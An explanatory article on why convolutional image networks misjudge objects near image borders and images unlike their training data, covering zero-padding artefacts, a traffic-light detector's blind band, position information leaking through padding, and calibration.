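# Why convolutional networks are unreliable near image borders and on images unlike their training data

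## How a convolutional network reaches a prediction, and two ways an image can be unusual

A convolutional neural network processes an image by applying small grids of numbers, called filters, at every position. Training adjusts these numbers on labelled example images until the network's outputs match the labels. Researchers were already using such networks to recognise characters in the 1990s. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) attributes much of their present wide use to a deep convolutional network that beat the best earlier results in the 2012 ImageNet contest for classifying photographs. Such a network can be very accurate on images that resemble its training data and still fail on images that don't, in ways that its test accuracy does not reveal.

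*MIND THE PAD* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) describes a traffic-light detector that found a small but visible light in one frame of a road video and missed it in the next. The main change between the frames was a slight vertical shift in the scene as the car moved forward. In one such scene, the detector gave a clearly visible light a score of 7 per cent, far too low to report a detection. Shifting the whole image up or down made the score high again.

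The other example is an image entirely unlike the training data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It misread 0.51 per cent of the test digits and gave its answers an average probability of 0.991. They then tested it on grey versions of photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of cats, dogs, trucks and other subjects. The network can answer only with one of the ten digits, so no answer is right for a cat, and an even spread would give each digit a probability of 0.1. The top probability averaged 0.492 across the photographs and went as high as 0.996.

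### From pixels to class probabilities

A grey image is a grid of brightness values, one per pixel. A typical filter is a 3 by 3 grid of numbers called weights. At each position in the image, the network multiplies each weight by the value of the pixel beneath it, adds up the nine products and usually adds a constant. If the weights are −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right, the products add up to 0 over a patch of even brightness, and to 3 over a patch that is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right. This filter therefore measures how much the brightness rises from left to right. The network slides the filter across the whole image, an operation called convolution, and the sums from each position form a new grid called a feature map.

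The same nine weights serve at every location, and this weight sharing is the main difference from older designs. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, gives the comparison for a tiny image of 16 by 16 pixels: a unit connected to every pixel needs 256 weights, while the filter needs nine however large the image grows. (On a colour image, which has three grids of values, a 3 by 3 filter has 27.)

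The network then applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces each number t in the feature map with max(0, t), so negative sums become 0 and positive ones stay the same. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear operation. A network that uses ReLU is called a ReLU network, and its overall function is piecewise linear, meaning it is linear within each of a finite number of regions of the space of possible inputs.

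A layer usually has dozens or hundreds of filters, and the filters in the next layer take all the resulting feature maps as input, so each layer combines the patterns of the one before. Each layer also widens the receptive field, the part of the image that can influence a given unit. Two 3 by 3 layers, for example, cover 5 by 5 pixels. Some layers also shrink the maps. They may move the filter two pixels at a time instead of one (a stride of 2), which is equivalent to keeping every second value, or they may pool, for example by keeping only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block. ResNet, a common family of image classifiers, has five of these downsampling layers, which reduce an image of 224 by 224 pixels to maps of 7 by 7.

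A classifier then usually reduces each of these last maps to a single number, its average or its maximum. A final layer computes a weighted sum of these pooled features for each class, which gives the raw class scores, or logits. A detector such as the one for traffic lights must locate objects, so it skips the pooling over the whole map and computes scores at every location, in that case on a 45 by 80 grid.

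The classifier's last step, softmax, turns logits into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With three classes and logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the first class, and its confidence, the largest softmax probability, is 0.67.

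These numbers must sum to 1 over the classes of the training set, whatever the image. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) therefore describes softmax as dividing the entire space of inputs among a fixed number of classes, so that every possible picture, including static, is assigned to one of them. The formula also depends only on differences between logits. Logits of −8, −9 and −10 give the same 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network can favor one class even when the evidence for every class is weak, as long as it is a little less weak for that one. The network has no built-in answer for "none of these", although detectors are a partial exception because they also score each location for "background". *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that rejecting images whose confidence falls below a threshold helps somewhat but does not deal with images made to fool the network.

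A confidence of 0.67 does not necessarily mean a 67 per cent chance of being right. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it correctly classifies four fifths of the images to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that calibration had got worse even as networks made fewer errors, and recommended temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant T before the softmax. With T = 2, the confidence in the worked example drops from 0.67 to 0.51 and the predicted class stays the same. By contrast, *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current models are underconfident on ordinary test images, and better calibrated than older ones when the images change.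 In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 networks, some convolutional and some of the newer transformer type, and found that those adapted from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. However, when *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested 16 pretrained encoders for Earth-observation images under simulated cloud, accuracy at the heaviest setting averaged 0.15 and the models were still overconfident. Calibration is an average over a set of images, so good calibration on one set does not guarantee good calibration on another.

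### What happens at the border

A 3 by 3 filter centred on a pixel in the outermost row extends one row past the edge of the image. If the network skips such positions, the feature map is smaller than its input. Dumoulin and Visin give the output width at a stride of 1 as i − k + 2p + 1, where i is the input width, k is the filter width and p is the number of pixels added on each side. With a 3 by 3 filter, a 5 by 5 input shrinks to 3 by 3 when p = 0 and keeps its size when p = 1. Twenty such layers without padding would make an image forty pixels narrower. Designers therefore surround each map with padding, most often zeros.

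Another reason is that pixels near the border enter fewer of a filter's sums than interior pixels do. Alsallakh and colleagues count nine sums for an interior pixel under a 3 by 3 filter, but only one for a corner pixel if there is no padding. Adding one ring of zeros raises the corner's count to four, which is still less than half the interior's, and the difference compounds from layer to layer. The zeros also distort the feature maps near the border, because they are values that the picture never contained.

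Away from the border, weight sharing makes a convolutional layer translation equivariant, which means that if an object moves two pixels to the right, the response to it in the feature map also moves two pixels to the right. If the network then keeps only the maximum of the map, the output does not change when the object moves, which is translation invariance. Birchfield's textbook, which an AI model largely wrote and which includes its code, shows the benefit on a toy task of telling a plus sign from a circle, with training shapes near the centre and test shapes near the corners. A network without convolutions classified 73.3 per cent of the test shapes correctly, and a small convolutional network classified 100 per cent correctly.

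This reasoning depends on the image having no borders, but real images have them. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, placed the same image patch in the top left or bottom right of a frame and trained a network to tell which. The network had one layer with a single 5 by 5 filter, zero padding, ReLU and a global maximum. It was always right, whereas a translation-invariant network could only have guessed. A filter can copy its input a short distance upwards, so that a patch at the very top falls outside the feature map and disappears, while a patch at the bottom remains. The global maximum then differs between the two positions.

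The border can affect more than the few pixels nearest to it, because receptive fields in deep networks are often larger than the image. Kayhan and van Gemert repeated the test with small photographs on a black background, widening the black margin each time. ResNet-18, a ResNet with 18 layers, could still distinguish the two positions at 128 pixels from the border, while no pixel in a standard 224-pixel image is more than 112 pixels from it. The researchers trained the networks to report position, so the result shows that position information is available but does not measure how much accuracy an ordinary classifier loses. Even filters trained only to classify ImageNet photographs, then frozen, carried position information. Downsampling also weakens equivariance, because with a stride of 2, a shift of one pixel changes which values the network keeps.

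### A rare position and an unfamiliar image

The traffic light and the cat are unusual in different ways. The traffic light is a familiar object that the detector has a label for, and only its position in the frame is unfavourable. The cat is unlike anything in the digit network's training set, and every answer the network can give is wrong.

The usual term for images of the latter kind is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that they come from a different source or process than the training images. Whether an image is OOD depends on the training set. A photograph of a cat is OOD for a network trained on digits but ordinary for one trained on CIFAR-10. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) defines OOD relative to a stated reference distribution and notes that earlier work, including the best-known papers, gave no mathematical definition. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*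 (2021), most researchers use the term only for images whose content belongs to none of the known classes (a semantic shift). Some also include images of known classes whose appearance has changed (a covariate shift), such as a familiar street in fog.

On the wider reading the two senses overlap, because an object in a rare position is itself a mild departure from the training data. Photographers choose where to point the camera, so objects appear in some positions more often than others. Kayhan and van Gemert mention that sofas tend to be near the bottom of photographs and the sky near the top, and Alsallakh and colleagues note that the objects in ImageNet are mostly away from the periphery. When a cup appears in the corner of the frame, the feature maps are disturbed and the network has also trained on few examples of cups in corners. A drop in accuracy near the border does not by itself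 show which of these problems is responsible.

### Wrong, confident and indeterminate

A prediction is wrong if it does not match what is in the image. The missed traffic light is an example, and looking at the picture was enough to identify the error.

A prediction is confident if its largest softmax probability is high, whether or not the prediction is correct. The digit network was justifiably confident on digits, but it was also confident on some photographs, where it had no basis for confidence. Handwritten letters fall between these two cases, and the network's confidence on them averaged 0.821. Letters are OOD for a digit network, but Hein and colleagues point out that a handwritten "o" can look exactly like a zero, in which case high confidence is hardly a fault.

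A prediction is indeterminate if the training data do not fix it, so that equally accurate networks trained on the same data can disagree about it. In *Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks*, Snapp and Shamir (2021) found that models with the same architecture and training data, differing only in details such as their random starting weights, gave different predictions on individual new examples, even when the data were simple and synthetic. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found the same in practical applications by changing, for instance, only the seed, the number that sets a training run's random choices. The networks did about equally well on ordinary test data but diverged on tests designed to probe them. A uniform decline would have shown only that the new tests were harder. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022)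 attributes this disagreement to the training objective, which measures error only on data like the training data.

Judging whether a prediction is wrong requires the true label, and judging whether it is confident requires only one network's output. Detecting indeterminacy requires training several networks and comparing their predictions. A confident prediction can still be indeterminate, since two networks may each put 0.99 on a different class. So can a correct one, if a network trained from another seed would have given a different answer. The photograph that the digit network labelled with 99.60 per cent confidence was a confident error, but we cannot tell from that figure whether a second network, trained on the same digits from another seed, would have chosen the same digit.

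## A traffic-light detector that misses lights in one band of the image

The detector that detected a traffic light in one video frame but missed it in another is a publicly available model built from standard parts. It uses the SSD design, which locates and labels objects in a single pass over the image. Its feature maps come from MobileNet-v1, a small network designed for mobile devices. It was trained on BSTLD, a dataset of road scenes in which people have marked the traffic lights. Alsallakh and colleagues examined the feature maps to find out why the detector missed the light.

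### Tracing the missed light to the padding

The detector finds small objects using the 512 feature maps of its eleventh convolutional layer. At each of the 45 by 80 locations, it computes category scores and the coordinates of a box around the possible object. The researchers averaged these maps over the whole test set. As expected for road scenes, one filter responded mainly to the top half of the picture and another mainly to the street. But the averages also contained straight lines that resembled nothing in the scenes, and the same lines appeared in the maps of individual images.

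The researchers then fed the network an all-zero image to separate the lines from the scenery. Because this image has no content, any variation across a feature map must come from the network itself. The average feature map was constant after the first layer. After the second, it was constant except for a one-pixel rim, where values were lower than the rest at the left border and higher at the other three. The rim became thicker and more varied with each layer, until there were several lines along every border. From about the eighth layer, the lines spread into the interior.

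Padding an all-zero image with zeros creates no contrast at the border, so the first layer is unaffected. But each filter adds a constant to its sums, so the first layer's output is generally not zero. When the second layer pads that output with zeros, it creates a contrast at the border that is unrelated to the image.

The lines affect the detector's scores. The detector weights the feature maps differently for each category, so the same line can raise one score and lower another. On the all-zero image, the detector correctly rated every location as background, but in a band near the top the background score was higher than elsewhere and the traffic-light score was much lower. A real traffic light in that band therefore has to raise its score further to be detected. The visible light that scored only 7 per cent was in this band, and the researchers moved it out by shifting the image.

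They also made a series of test images, each with one traffic light at a different location, and mapped the detector's score for each. The detector failed exactly when the light was inside the band. This is good evidence for the diagnosis, because the researchers had located the band using an image with no traffic light. The lines also disturbed the predicted boxes, so the detector could find a light but misplace its box.

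### How zeros at the border spread inwards

A single row of numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose every value in the row is 1 and the filter is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which averages each value with its two neighbours. The result is 1 in the interior. At the first position, the left neighbour is a padding zero, so the result is (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2/3.

A second layer with the same filter gives (0 + 2/3 + 1)/3 = 5/9 at the first position. At the second position it gives (2/3 + 1 + 1)/3 = 8/9, although the filter doesn't touch any padding there. It picks up the error that the first layer left behind. A third layer carries the error one position further:

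| Layers applied | 1st position | 2nd position | 3rd position | 4th position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5/9 | 8/9 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 13/27 | 22/27 | 26/27 | 1 |

The affected band at each end of the row widens by one position per layer. Downsampling widens the bands further in pixels of the original image. After four stride-2 layers, neighbouring positions in the feature map are sixteen pixels apart, so each further layer extends each band by sixteen pixels.

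An averaging filter can only lower the values near the border. Trained filters also have negative weights, and where a negative weight falls on a padding zero, the sum goes up. For example, the filter (−1/3, 1, 1/3) applied to a row of ones gives 1 in the interior, 4/3 at the left end and 2/3 at the right end. A lopsided filter can therefore brighten one border and darken the opposite one, much as in the detector's second layer. How the errors build up also depends on the steps between convolutions. Alsallakh and colleagues partly attribute the blind spot to ReLU, which leaves only positive artefacts, and to batch normalisation, which brings different feature maps into a similar range.

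The fractions in the table also measure how much each pixel can contribute to the output. Through three layers of this filter, a value in the interior can reach the output by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 routes. A value at the end of the row has 13, because the other 14 would pass through the padding. In a two-dimensional image, a corner pixel has 13 × 13 = 169 routes, compared with 27 × 27 = 729 for an interior pixel.

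Alsallakh and colleagues call this imbalance foveation, after the eye, which sees most sharply at the centre of its gaze. They map it by setting every weight in the network to 1 and counting the routes from each pixel to the output. *Convolution Can Incur Foveation Effects*, a later paper by Yuan, Alsallakh and colleagues, presents an interactive version of this foveation map to help people choose a padding method. With zero padding, the disadvantaged margin grows with depth. ResNet-101 has twice as many layers with filters larger than one pixel as ResNet-50, and its margin is twice as wide. The margin also takes up a larger share of a small image than of a large one. Without padding, the disadvantage extends over much of the image.

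The blind band comes from the line artefacts, which add a pattern that the image never contained. Foveation weakens the contribution of real pixels near the border, which is part of the reason small objects right at the border are hard to detect even where there is no blind band.

### Zeros that count on only two sides

The detector's artefacts differed from border to border, and its filters were lopsided. The researchers traced both to downsampling. For example, adding one column of zeros to each side of a feature map 224 columns wide makes it 226 columns wide. A filter three columns wide that moves two columns at a time covers columns 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, and so on up to 223 to 225. The next step would need a column 227, so the filter stops. It therefore uses the zeros in column 1 but never those in column 226. The same happens vertically, so the padding takes effect only at the left and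 top.

One more column of input fixes this. A map 225 columns wide becomes 227 with padding, the last placement covers columns 225 to 227, and the zeros on both sides enter one sum each. In general, the padding is even if

n_in = s(n_out − 1) + k − 2p

where n_in and n_out are the widths of the map before and after the layer, s is the stride, k is the filter width and p is the padding on each side. With s = 2, k = 3 and p = 1 this becomes n_in = 2n_out − 1, so the incoming map must have an odd width. ResNet and MobileNet have five downsampling layers, and the condition holds at all five only if the image width is one more than a multiple of 32, such as 193, 225 or 257. The usual ImageNet size of 224 fails at every one of them, since Alsallakh and colleagues list the successive widths as 224, 112, 56, 28 and 14. Starting from 225, they are 225, 113, 57, 29 and 15.

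During training at 224 pixels, the filters in these layers meet zeros at their top and left far more often than at their bottom and right, and their weights adapt to that. In three ResNets that had already learned from 224-pixel images, the average filters next to some downsampling layers were strongly asymmetric. The researchers then trained the networks again on 225-pixel images. They added a single row and column of constant value, on sides chosen at random, so the larger images carried no extra information. The filters became much more symmetric, and accuracy rose in all five networks they tested:

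| Network | Accuracy at 224 pixels | Accuracy at 225 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 68.19% | 68.80% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.93% | 70.27% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.30% | 73.72% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.65% | 76.01% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.37% | 77.67% |

Image size alone doesn't explain the gain, because ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 did not improve further at 226 pixels. Results from VGG networks, which shrink their maps by pooling without padding, also support this, since most of their average filters stayed symmetric even at a size that did not fit.

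The gains are small, though, and the table gives only one figure for each network and size, so it doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. In *Partial Convolution based Padding*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-50 with zero padding five times and got accuracies between 75.99 and 76.24 per cent. The gain of 0.36 points is slightly larger than that range. But their average of 76.13 is higher than both ResNet-50 figures in the table, so details of the training procedure can matter more than the extra pixel. Still, accuracy improved in all five comparisons, so uneven padding probably does some harm.

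### What to put beyond the border

Zeros are only one choice. Suppose a row begins a, b, c and ends x, y, z, and a filter needs two extra values to the left of a:

| Method | Values placed before a | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero padding | 0, 0 | Line artefacts, lopsided filters, weaker contribution from pixels near the border |
| Mirror padding that repeats the border pixel (symmetric) | b, a | Pixels near the border fall under some filter weights more often than others |
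| Mirror padding that leaves it out (reflect) | c, b | The border pixel contributes less than pixels just inside it |
| Replication padding | a, a | The border pixel contributes too much |
| Circular padding | y, z | Opposite sides of the picture meet, which makes sense only for panoramas |
| Partial convolution | None | Pixels contribute unequally near the border, and the rescaled sums rest on less of the image |

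Partial convolution treats the area outside the image as missing data. It sums only the real values under the filter and scales up the result to compensate for the missing values. In the row of ones, the filter at the first position covers two real values out of three, so the sum of 2/3 is multiplied by 3/2 to give 1. With a 3 by 3 filter on an image, the factor is 9/6 along a side and 9/4 in a corner. The copying methods also give 1 everywhere on a row of ones. On a real picture, however, all of these methods rely on guesses about what lies outside the frame.

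When the padding is one pixel wide, replication and symmetric mirror padding are the same, and each pixel enters nine sums under a 3 by 3 filter. Circular padding uses every pixel equally often at any width. Alsallakh and colleagues say that zero padding can make training and running a network as much as 50 per cent faster than other methods do. Liu and colleagues measured a smaller difference for partial convolution, which took about 4 per cent more running time once the network had stored the scaling factors.

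They also compared four of these methods on ImageNet, training five networks five times with each. Partial convolution beat zero padding in every network, by between 0.25 and 0.69 percentage points on average. Reflect padding was worse than zeros in three of the networks and practically level in the other two, while replication stayed within 0.16 points of zeros. So filling the border with plausible pixels is not enough to improve a classifier. Networks trained with zeros also came to depend on them, and lost a lot of accuracy when the researchers changed the padding afterwards. Those trained with partial convolution hardly changed.

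Border errors matter more when a network has to produce a correct value at every location. *Physics-based machine learning for mantle convection simulations* (2025) describes a network that predicts how rock flows inside a planet. Both zero and replication padding reduced its accuracy at the borders. When the simulation used the predicted flow to move heat, those errors produced false bubbles of hot material that rose quickly and destabilised the solution. The remedy was to train separate filters for the borders and corners.

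Padding had a milder effect in *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025), which tested networks that increase the resolution of images. After training, the error near the border was roughly the same with every padding method, including zeros. Total error was slightly higher with zeros, which fits the idea that the network uses some of its capacity to compensate for them. A network can thus learn to correct for its padding, at least partly, although the traffic-light detector was trained with zeros and still had its blind band.

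### The detector with mirror padding

Alsallakh and colleagues first changed the detector's padding to symmetric mirror padding. The map of detection scores became nearly even, apart from a regular ripple caused by the grid of locations where the detector computes its scores. The detector could now detect lights in the former blind band. The researchers then retrained it with mirror padding, using the original procedure. This comparison is fairer because Liu and colleagues found that networks are sensitive to padding changes made after training.

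They measured the result as average precision, which combines the fraction of lights a detector finds with the fraction of its reports that are correct, across all score thresholds. A report counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough, where overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

| Required overlap | Zero padding | Mirror padding |
|---|---|---|
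| 0.20 | 80.24% | 83.20% |
| 0.50 | 49.58% | 57% |
| 0.75 | 3.7% | 8.44% |
| 0.90 | 0.007% | 0.02% |

The gain is more than seven points at an overlap of 0.50, a common standard, but only three at 0.20, where a rough box is good enough. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from placing boxes more accurately rather than from finding lights that the detector had missed entirely. This fits the earlier finding that the lines disturbed the boxes as well as the scores.

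These figures cover all the lights in the test set, wherever they appear in the image. They do not measure how many lights the original detector missed because of the band, or how often a car on the road would encounter the problem. They also include no spread over repeated training runs, so nobody knows whether a second detector trained on the same scenes would have a band in the same place, or at all. The right and bottom borders remained difficult after the change because the image size still caused uneven padding.

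Alsallakh and colleagues give examples of similar problems in detectors for faces and masks and in networks that label every pixel. Their study shows how one detector came to have a blind spot, but not how much worse detectors in general perform near the border. They also note that aliasing, a side effect of downsampling, can make detections come and go between frames in the same way. In this detector, the band stays in a fixed position and disappears under mirror padding, which suggests that zero padding is the cause.

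The detector can give a low score, such as 7 per cent, to either a visible light in the blind band or an empty patch of sky, so users cannot tell the two apart from the score alone.

### Padding artefacts inside other networks

Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023), in *Padding Aware Neurons*, later searched three widely used image classifiers for filters that respond specifically to the padded border. They compared each filter's outputs along the top row, the bottom row and the two outermost columns, each taken separately, with its outputs from the rest of the map. To measure the difference, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely separate ones.

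A large gap between a filter's border and interior outputs isn't enough to show that it detects padding, because zeros next to a picture form a sharp, straight contour, and many ordinary filters respond to contours anywhere. The researchers therefore made a second comparison using only the most extreme interior outputs, which for a contour detector would be its responses to real contours. They counted a filter as padding-aware if its outputs at some border stood out in both comparisons, with a statistic above 0.5.

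By this test, 81 filters in ResNet-50 were padding-aware, or 2.0 per cent of those examined. The shares were 2.7 per cent in MobileNetV3 and 1.7 per cent in GoogLeNet. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 raised the ResNet-50 count to 193. About three quarters of the padding-aware filters responded to only one border. In the examples the researchers examined closely, the special response disappeared when they replaced the zeros with reflect padding. One ResNet-50 filter responded to the second row from the top, where its 3 by 3 window covers no padding. It must have received information about the padding from an earlier layer, as the second position in the row of ones did.

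To test whether these filters matter, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues switched only the 81 padding-aware filters in ResNet-50 to reflect padding. As a control, they did the same to 81 other filters chosen at random from the same layers. They then summed the network's predicted probability for each class over all the ImageNet validation images. Switching the padding-aware filters shifted the totals for most classes. For example, the total for "drum" fell by 9 per cent and that for "cheetah" rose by 10 per cent. Switching the random filters had little effect on most classes.

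However, the padding information shifted probabilities but seldom changed the predicted class. Among the 5,000 images whose logits moved most, the prediction changed for only 67, and the network misclassified the 30 most affected images both before and after. The contrast with the traffic-light detector makes sense, because a classifier pools its features over the whole map. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also warn that a row of zeros inside a picture could activate the same filters, and they suggest adding such rows at random during training.

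In a more recent case, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (*How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, 2026) examined a large network that predicts the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching videos. They sampled 2,000 units from each of several layers and grouped them by their responses to moving patterns. In the convolutional layers, one group was highly active throughout every trial, whatever the pattern or its direction. The researchers knew of no counterpart to this group in the mouse.

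These units were near the borders of the feature maps, and their activity was a padding artefact. When the researchers sampled only from the central regions, the group disappeared, as did a rise in activity at the start of each trial that had looked like a response developing over time. They found the same artefact in a second, independently built model of mouse vision. Because their sampling favoured highly active units, the size of the group is weak evidence of how common such units are.

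The artefact may have little effect on the network's predictions. Bertram and colleagues found that a later attention layer can filter it out, and that a subsequent convolution brings it back but the final stage uses only values from units near the centre. The artefact matters more to researchers who use the network as a stand-in for the brain, since they could mistake the effect of padding for a property of mouse vision.

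## Objects moved towards the border: how much is lost, and whether padding is to blame

The traffic-light detector missed lights in one band near the top of the frame, but its precision was measured over the whole frame. To measure how performance changes towards the border, a test needs to show the same object at many distances from it. Wloka and Tsotsos (2020), in *An Empirical Method to Quantify the Peripheral Performance Degradation in Deep Networks*, built such a test for Mask R-CNN, a widely used network that finds objects, labels them and traces their outlines. They chose the pretrained version in the torchvision software library so that the results would apply to as many users as possible.

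### Moving the frame instead of the object

The researchers cut 284 objects, including cows, cars, suitcases and birds, out of photographs from COCO, the dataset whose categories Mask R-CNN had learned. They pasted them into 34 high-resolution scenes that contained nothing else from those categories. They put each object only where it could plausibly appear, so they might place an aeroplane in the sky, but not a bear. This gave 3,980 object-scene pairs. They used four object sizes for each pair, which made 15,920 test images.

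They cut square crops 800 pixels wide from each image. The crop moved while the object stayed in place in the scene, so the same object could lie against the border of one crop and near the centre of another. They tested up to 20 distances in each direction, spaced most closely near the border.

Dragging the object across a fixed picture would be simpler, but its surroundings would change at every step. A bird moved from clear sky to bare branches may become harder to detect even if the border has no effect. Wloka and Tsotsos also mention an earlier experiment in which moving an object around a scene changed a network's output, possibly because the network's representations of different objects interfered with one another. Moving the frame keeps the object, its immediate background and any flaws in the pasting the same. However, the frame cuts off the scenery on one side of an object at the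 border, and on two sides of an object in a corner, so the network has less context there.

The detection rate is the share of images in which at least one of the network's predictions overlapped the object, whatever label it gave.

| Longest side of the object | Loss in detection rate |
|---|---|
| 40 pixels | About 10 to 15 percentage points as far as 75 pixels from the border |
| 64 pixels | 7 to 10 points right at the border, about 3 points across the 75-pixel band |
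| 96 pixels | 2 to 3 points along the border, about 6 in the corner |
| 144 pixels | Less than 2 points, even in the corner |

If only correctly labelled detections count, the loss is 5 to 10 points for the smallest objects and 3 to 5 for the largest in the corner. A 75-pixel band around the border covers about a third of an 800-pixel image, so the problem affects more than a thin rim. Large objects do better, probably because much of their area is well inside the frame even when one side touches the border.

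Confidence also fell towards the border and was lowest in the corners, although the drop was marginal for the largest objects. Missed objects did not cause this drop, because the averages include only successful detections. Applying one confidence threshold to the whole frame will therefore discard more objects near the border than at the centre. The accuracy of the outlines did not consistently decline. For the smallest objects, the outlines were most accurate at the border and in the corner, perhaps because the network detected only the easiest objects there.

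These losses matter when software divides a very large image into tiles and processes each tile separately. An object in the middle of the image can then lie at the border of a tile. Wloka and Tsotsos suggest using measurements like theirs to decide how much neighbouring tiles should overlap.

### Photographs with little in the corners

Wloka and Tsotsos attribute the losses to padding, and the pattern of losses fits that explanation. The losses are greater at the border than elsewhere, greatest in the corners, and smaller for objects that extend beyond the affected band. But Wloka and Tsotsos tested only one network with one kind of padding, and there is another explanation.

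Photographers tend to keep their subjects away from the border, a habit called photographer bias. The same paper maps its effect by stretching every image in COCO's 2017 validation set to the same square and adding up the outlines of all the labelled objects. Most objects lie just below the centre. Few lie along the borders, and the upper corners are especially empty. *HiddenObjects* (2026) reports the same concentration near the centre in ImageNet and other collections. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026) reports that objects cluster near the centre even in VisDrone, a set of images taken from drones.

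Having too few training examples with objects in corners would also make performance worst there and better towards the centre. Testing a pretrained network cannot show whether padding or this shortage is to blame, because the network was trained with both zero padding and few objects near the borders. Changing the padding afterwards doesn't help, since networks trained with zero padding lose accuracy when the padding changes.

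Wloka and Tsotsos found no significant difference between Mask R-CNN's performance near the top of the frame and near the bottom. If performance simply followed the number of training examples, it should be worse near the top, so this counts a little against photographer bias as the whole explanation. However, the uneven padding that Alsallakh and colleagues described would also make opposite borders differ, so the result doesn't clearly favour padding either.

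Because a convolutional network shares weights across positions, a filter that learned to respond to a cup handle at the centre should also respond to one in the corner. The shortage of corner examples caused by photographer bias can therefore do harm only if the network's calculations differ between the corner and the centre. Padding creates such a difference, so the two explanations may depend on each other: padding makes position detectable, and the training photographs determine what the network learns to do with it.

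### How zeros reveal position

The filter (−1, 1, 0) subtracts from each value its left neighbour. On a row of ones with a padding zero beyond each end, it gives 1 − 1 = 0 everywhere except the first position, where it gives 1 − 0 = 1. The output, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on, marks the left border. A filter (1, 0, 0) in the next layer copies every value one place to the right and gives 0, 1, 0, 0. Another such layer gives 0, 0, 1, 0.

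Other filters can pass the earlier maps on unchanged, so all three are available to a later layer. If that layer adds them with weights 1, 2 and 3, its output begins 1, 2, 3, which is each value's position in the row. With replication padding, the value before the first would be 1 instead of 0, so the first filter would give 0 everywhere and the network would have no marker to pass on.

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether ordinary classifiers contain information of this kind. They froze the weights of two networks trained on ImageNet, VGG16 and ResNet-152. They then trained one small extra layer, without padding, to turn the networks' feature maps into a fixed pattern, such as a ramp that rises from left to right. The pattern was the same for every photograph, so the photograph's content did not help predict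 it.

They scored the results by rank correlation, which is 1 if the output rises in exactly the same order as the ramp and 0 if the two are unrelated. The extra layer scored 0.012 when it used the photographs directly, 0.742 with VGG16's feature maps and 0.933 with those of ResNet-152. On a blank white image, the ResNet-152 score was 0.994. The information therefore came from the network, and picture content only made it harder to extract.

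Later layers contained more of it. The score was 0.101 using only the first of VGG16's five stages and 0.657 using only the last. Later stages also have more feature maps, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the score still rose from 0.610 to 0.657 between the last two stages, which have the same number. This fits a signal that starts at the border and spreads inwards.

When the researchers removed VGG16's padding, the score with all five stages fell from 0.742 to 0.381. They kept the weights that the network had learned with padding, so part of the fall may come from the mismatch. A later paper by an overlapping group, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, avoided this problem by training a small five-layer network separately with each padding method. The scores for the left-to-right ramp were:

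| Padding during training | Rank correlation with the ramp |
|---|---|
| Partial convolution | 0.424 |
| Zeros | 0.406 |
| Circular | 0.296 |
| Replication | 0.218 |
| Reflect | 0.212 |
| None | 0.204 |

The rescaling in partial convolution evidently doesn't hide where the border is. Circular padding comes next, probably because opposite sides of a photograph seldom match and the filters can detect the join between them. Reflect and replication padding continue the picture smoothly and score little higher than no padding.

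### A network that learns the wrong lesson from position

These experiments show that position information is present in the feature maps. Kayhan and van Gemert tested whether a network will use it when the task doesn't require it. They made small black images containing a red block and a green block. The task was to identify which block was on the left, so their vertical position was irrelevant. But in the training images, pairs with red on the left were always near the top and pairs with green on the left were always near the bottom, which is an extreme form of photographer bias.

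One test set had the same arrangement, and the other reversed it. A network that ignored height would do equally well on both. The researchers trained a four-layer network ten times with each method:

| Padding | Same arrangement | Reversed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zeros, usual width | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Zeros, wider ring | 89.7% | 89.7% |

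With the usual zero padding, the network had learned to classify by vertical position and misclassified more than nine in ten of the reversed images. Kayhan and van Gemert recommend a wider ring of zeros, broad enough for every weight in the filter to pass over every pixel, so that a block near the border produces the same set of responses as one at the centre. With 3 by 3 filters, this takes two rows of zeros on each side instead of one.

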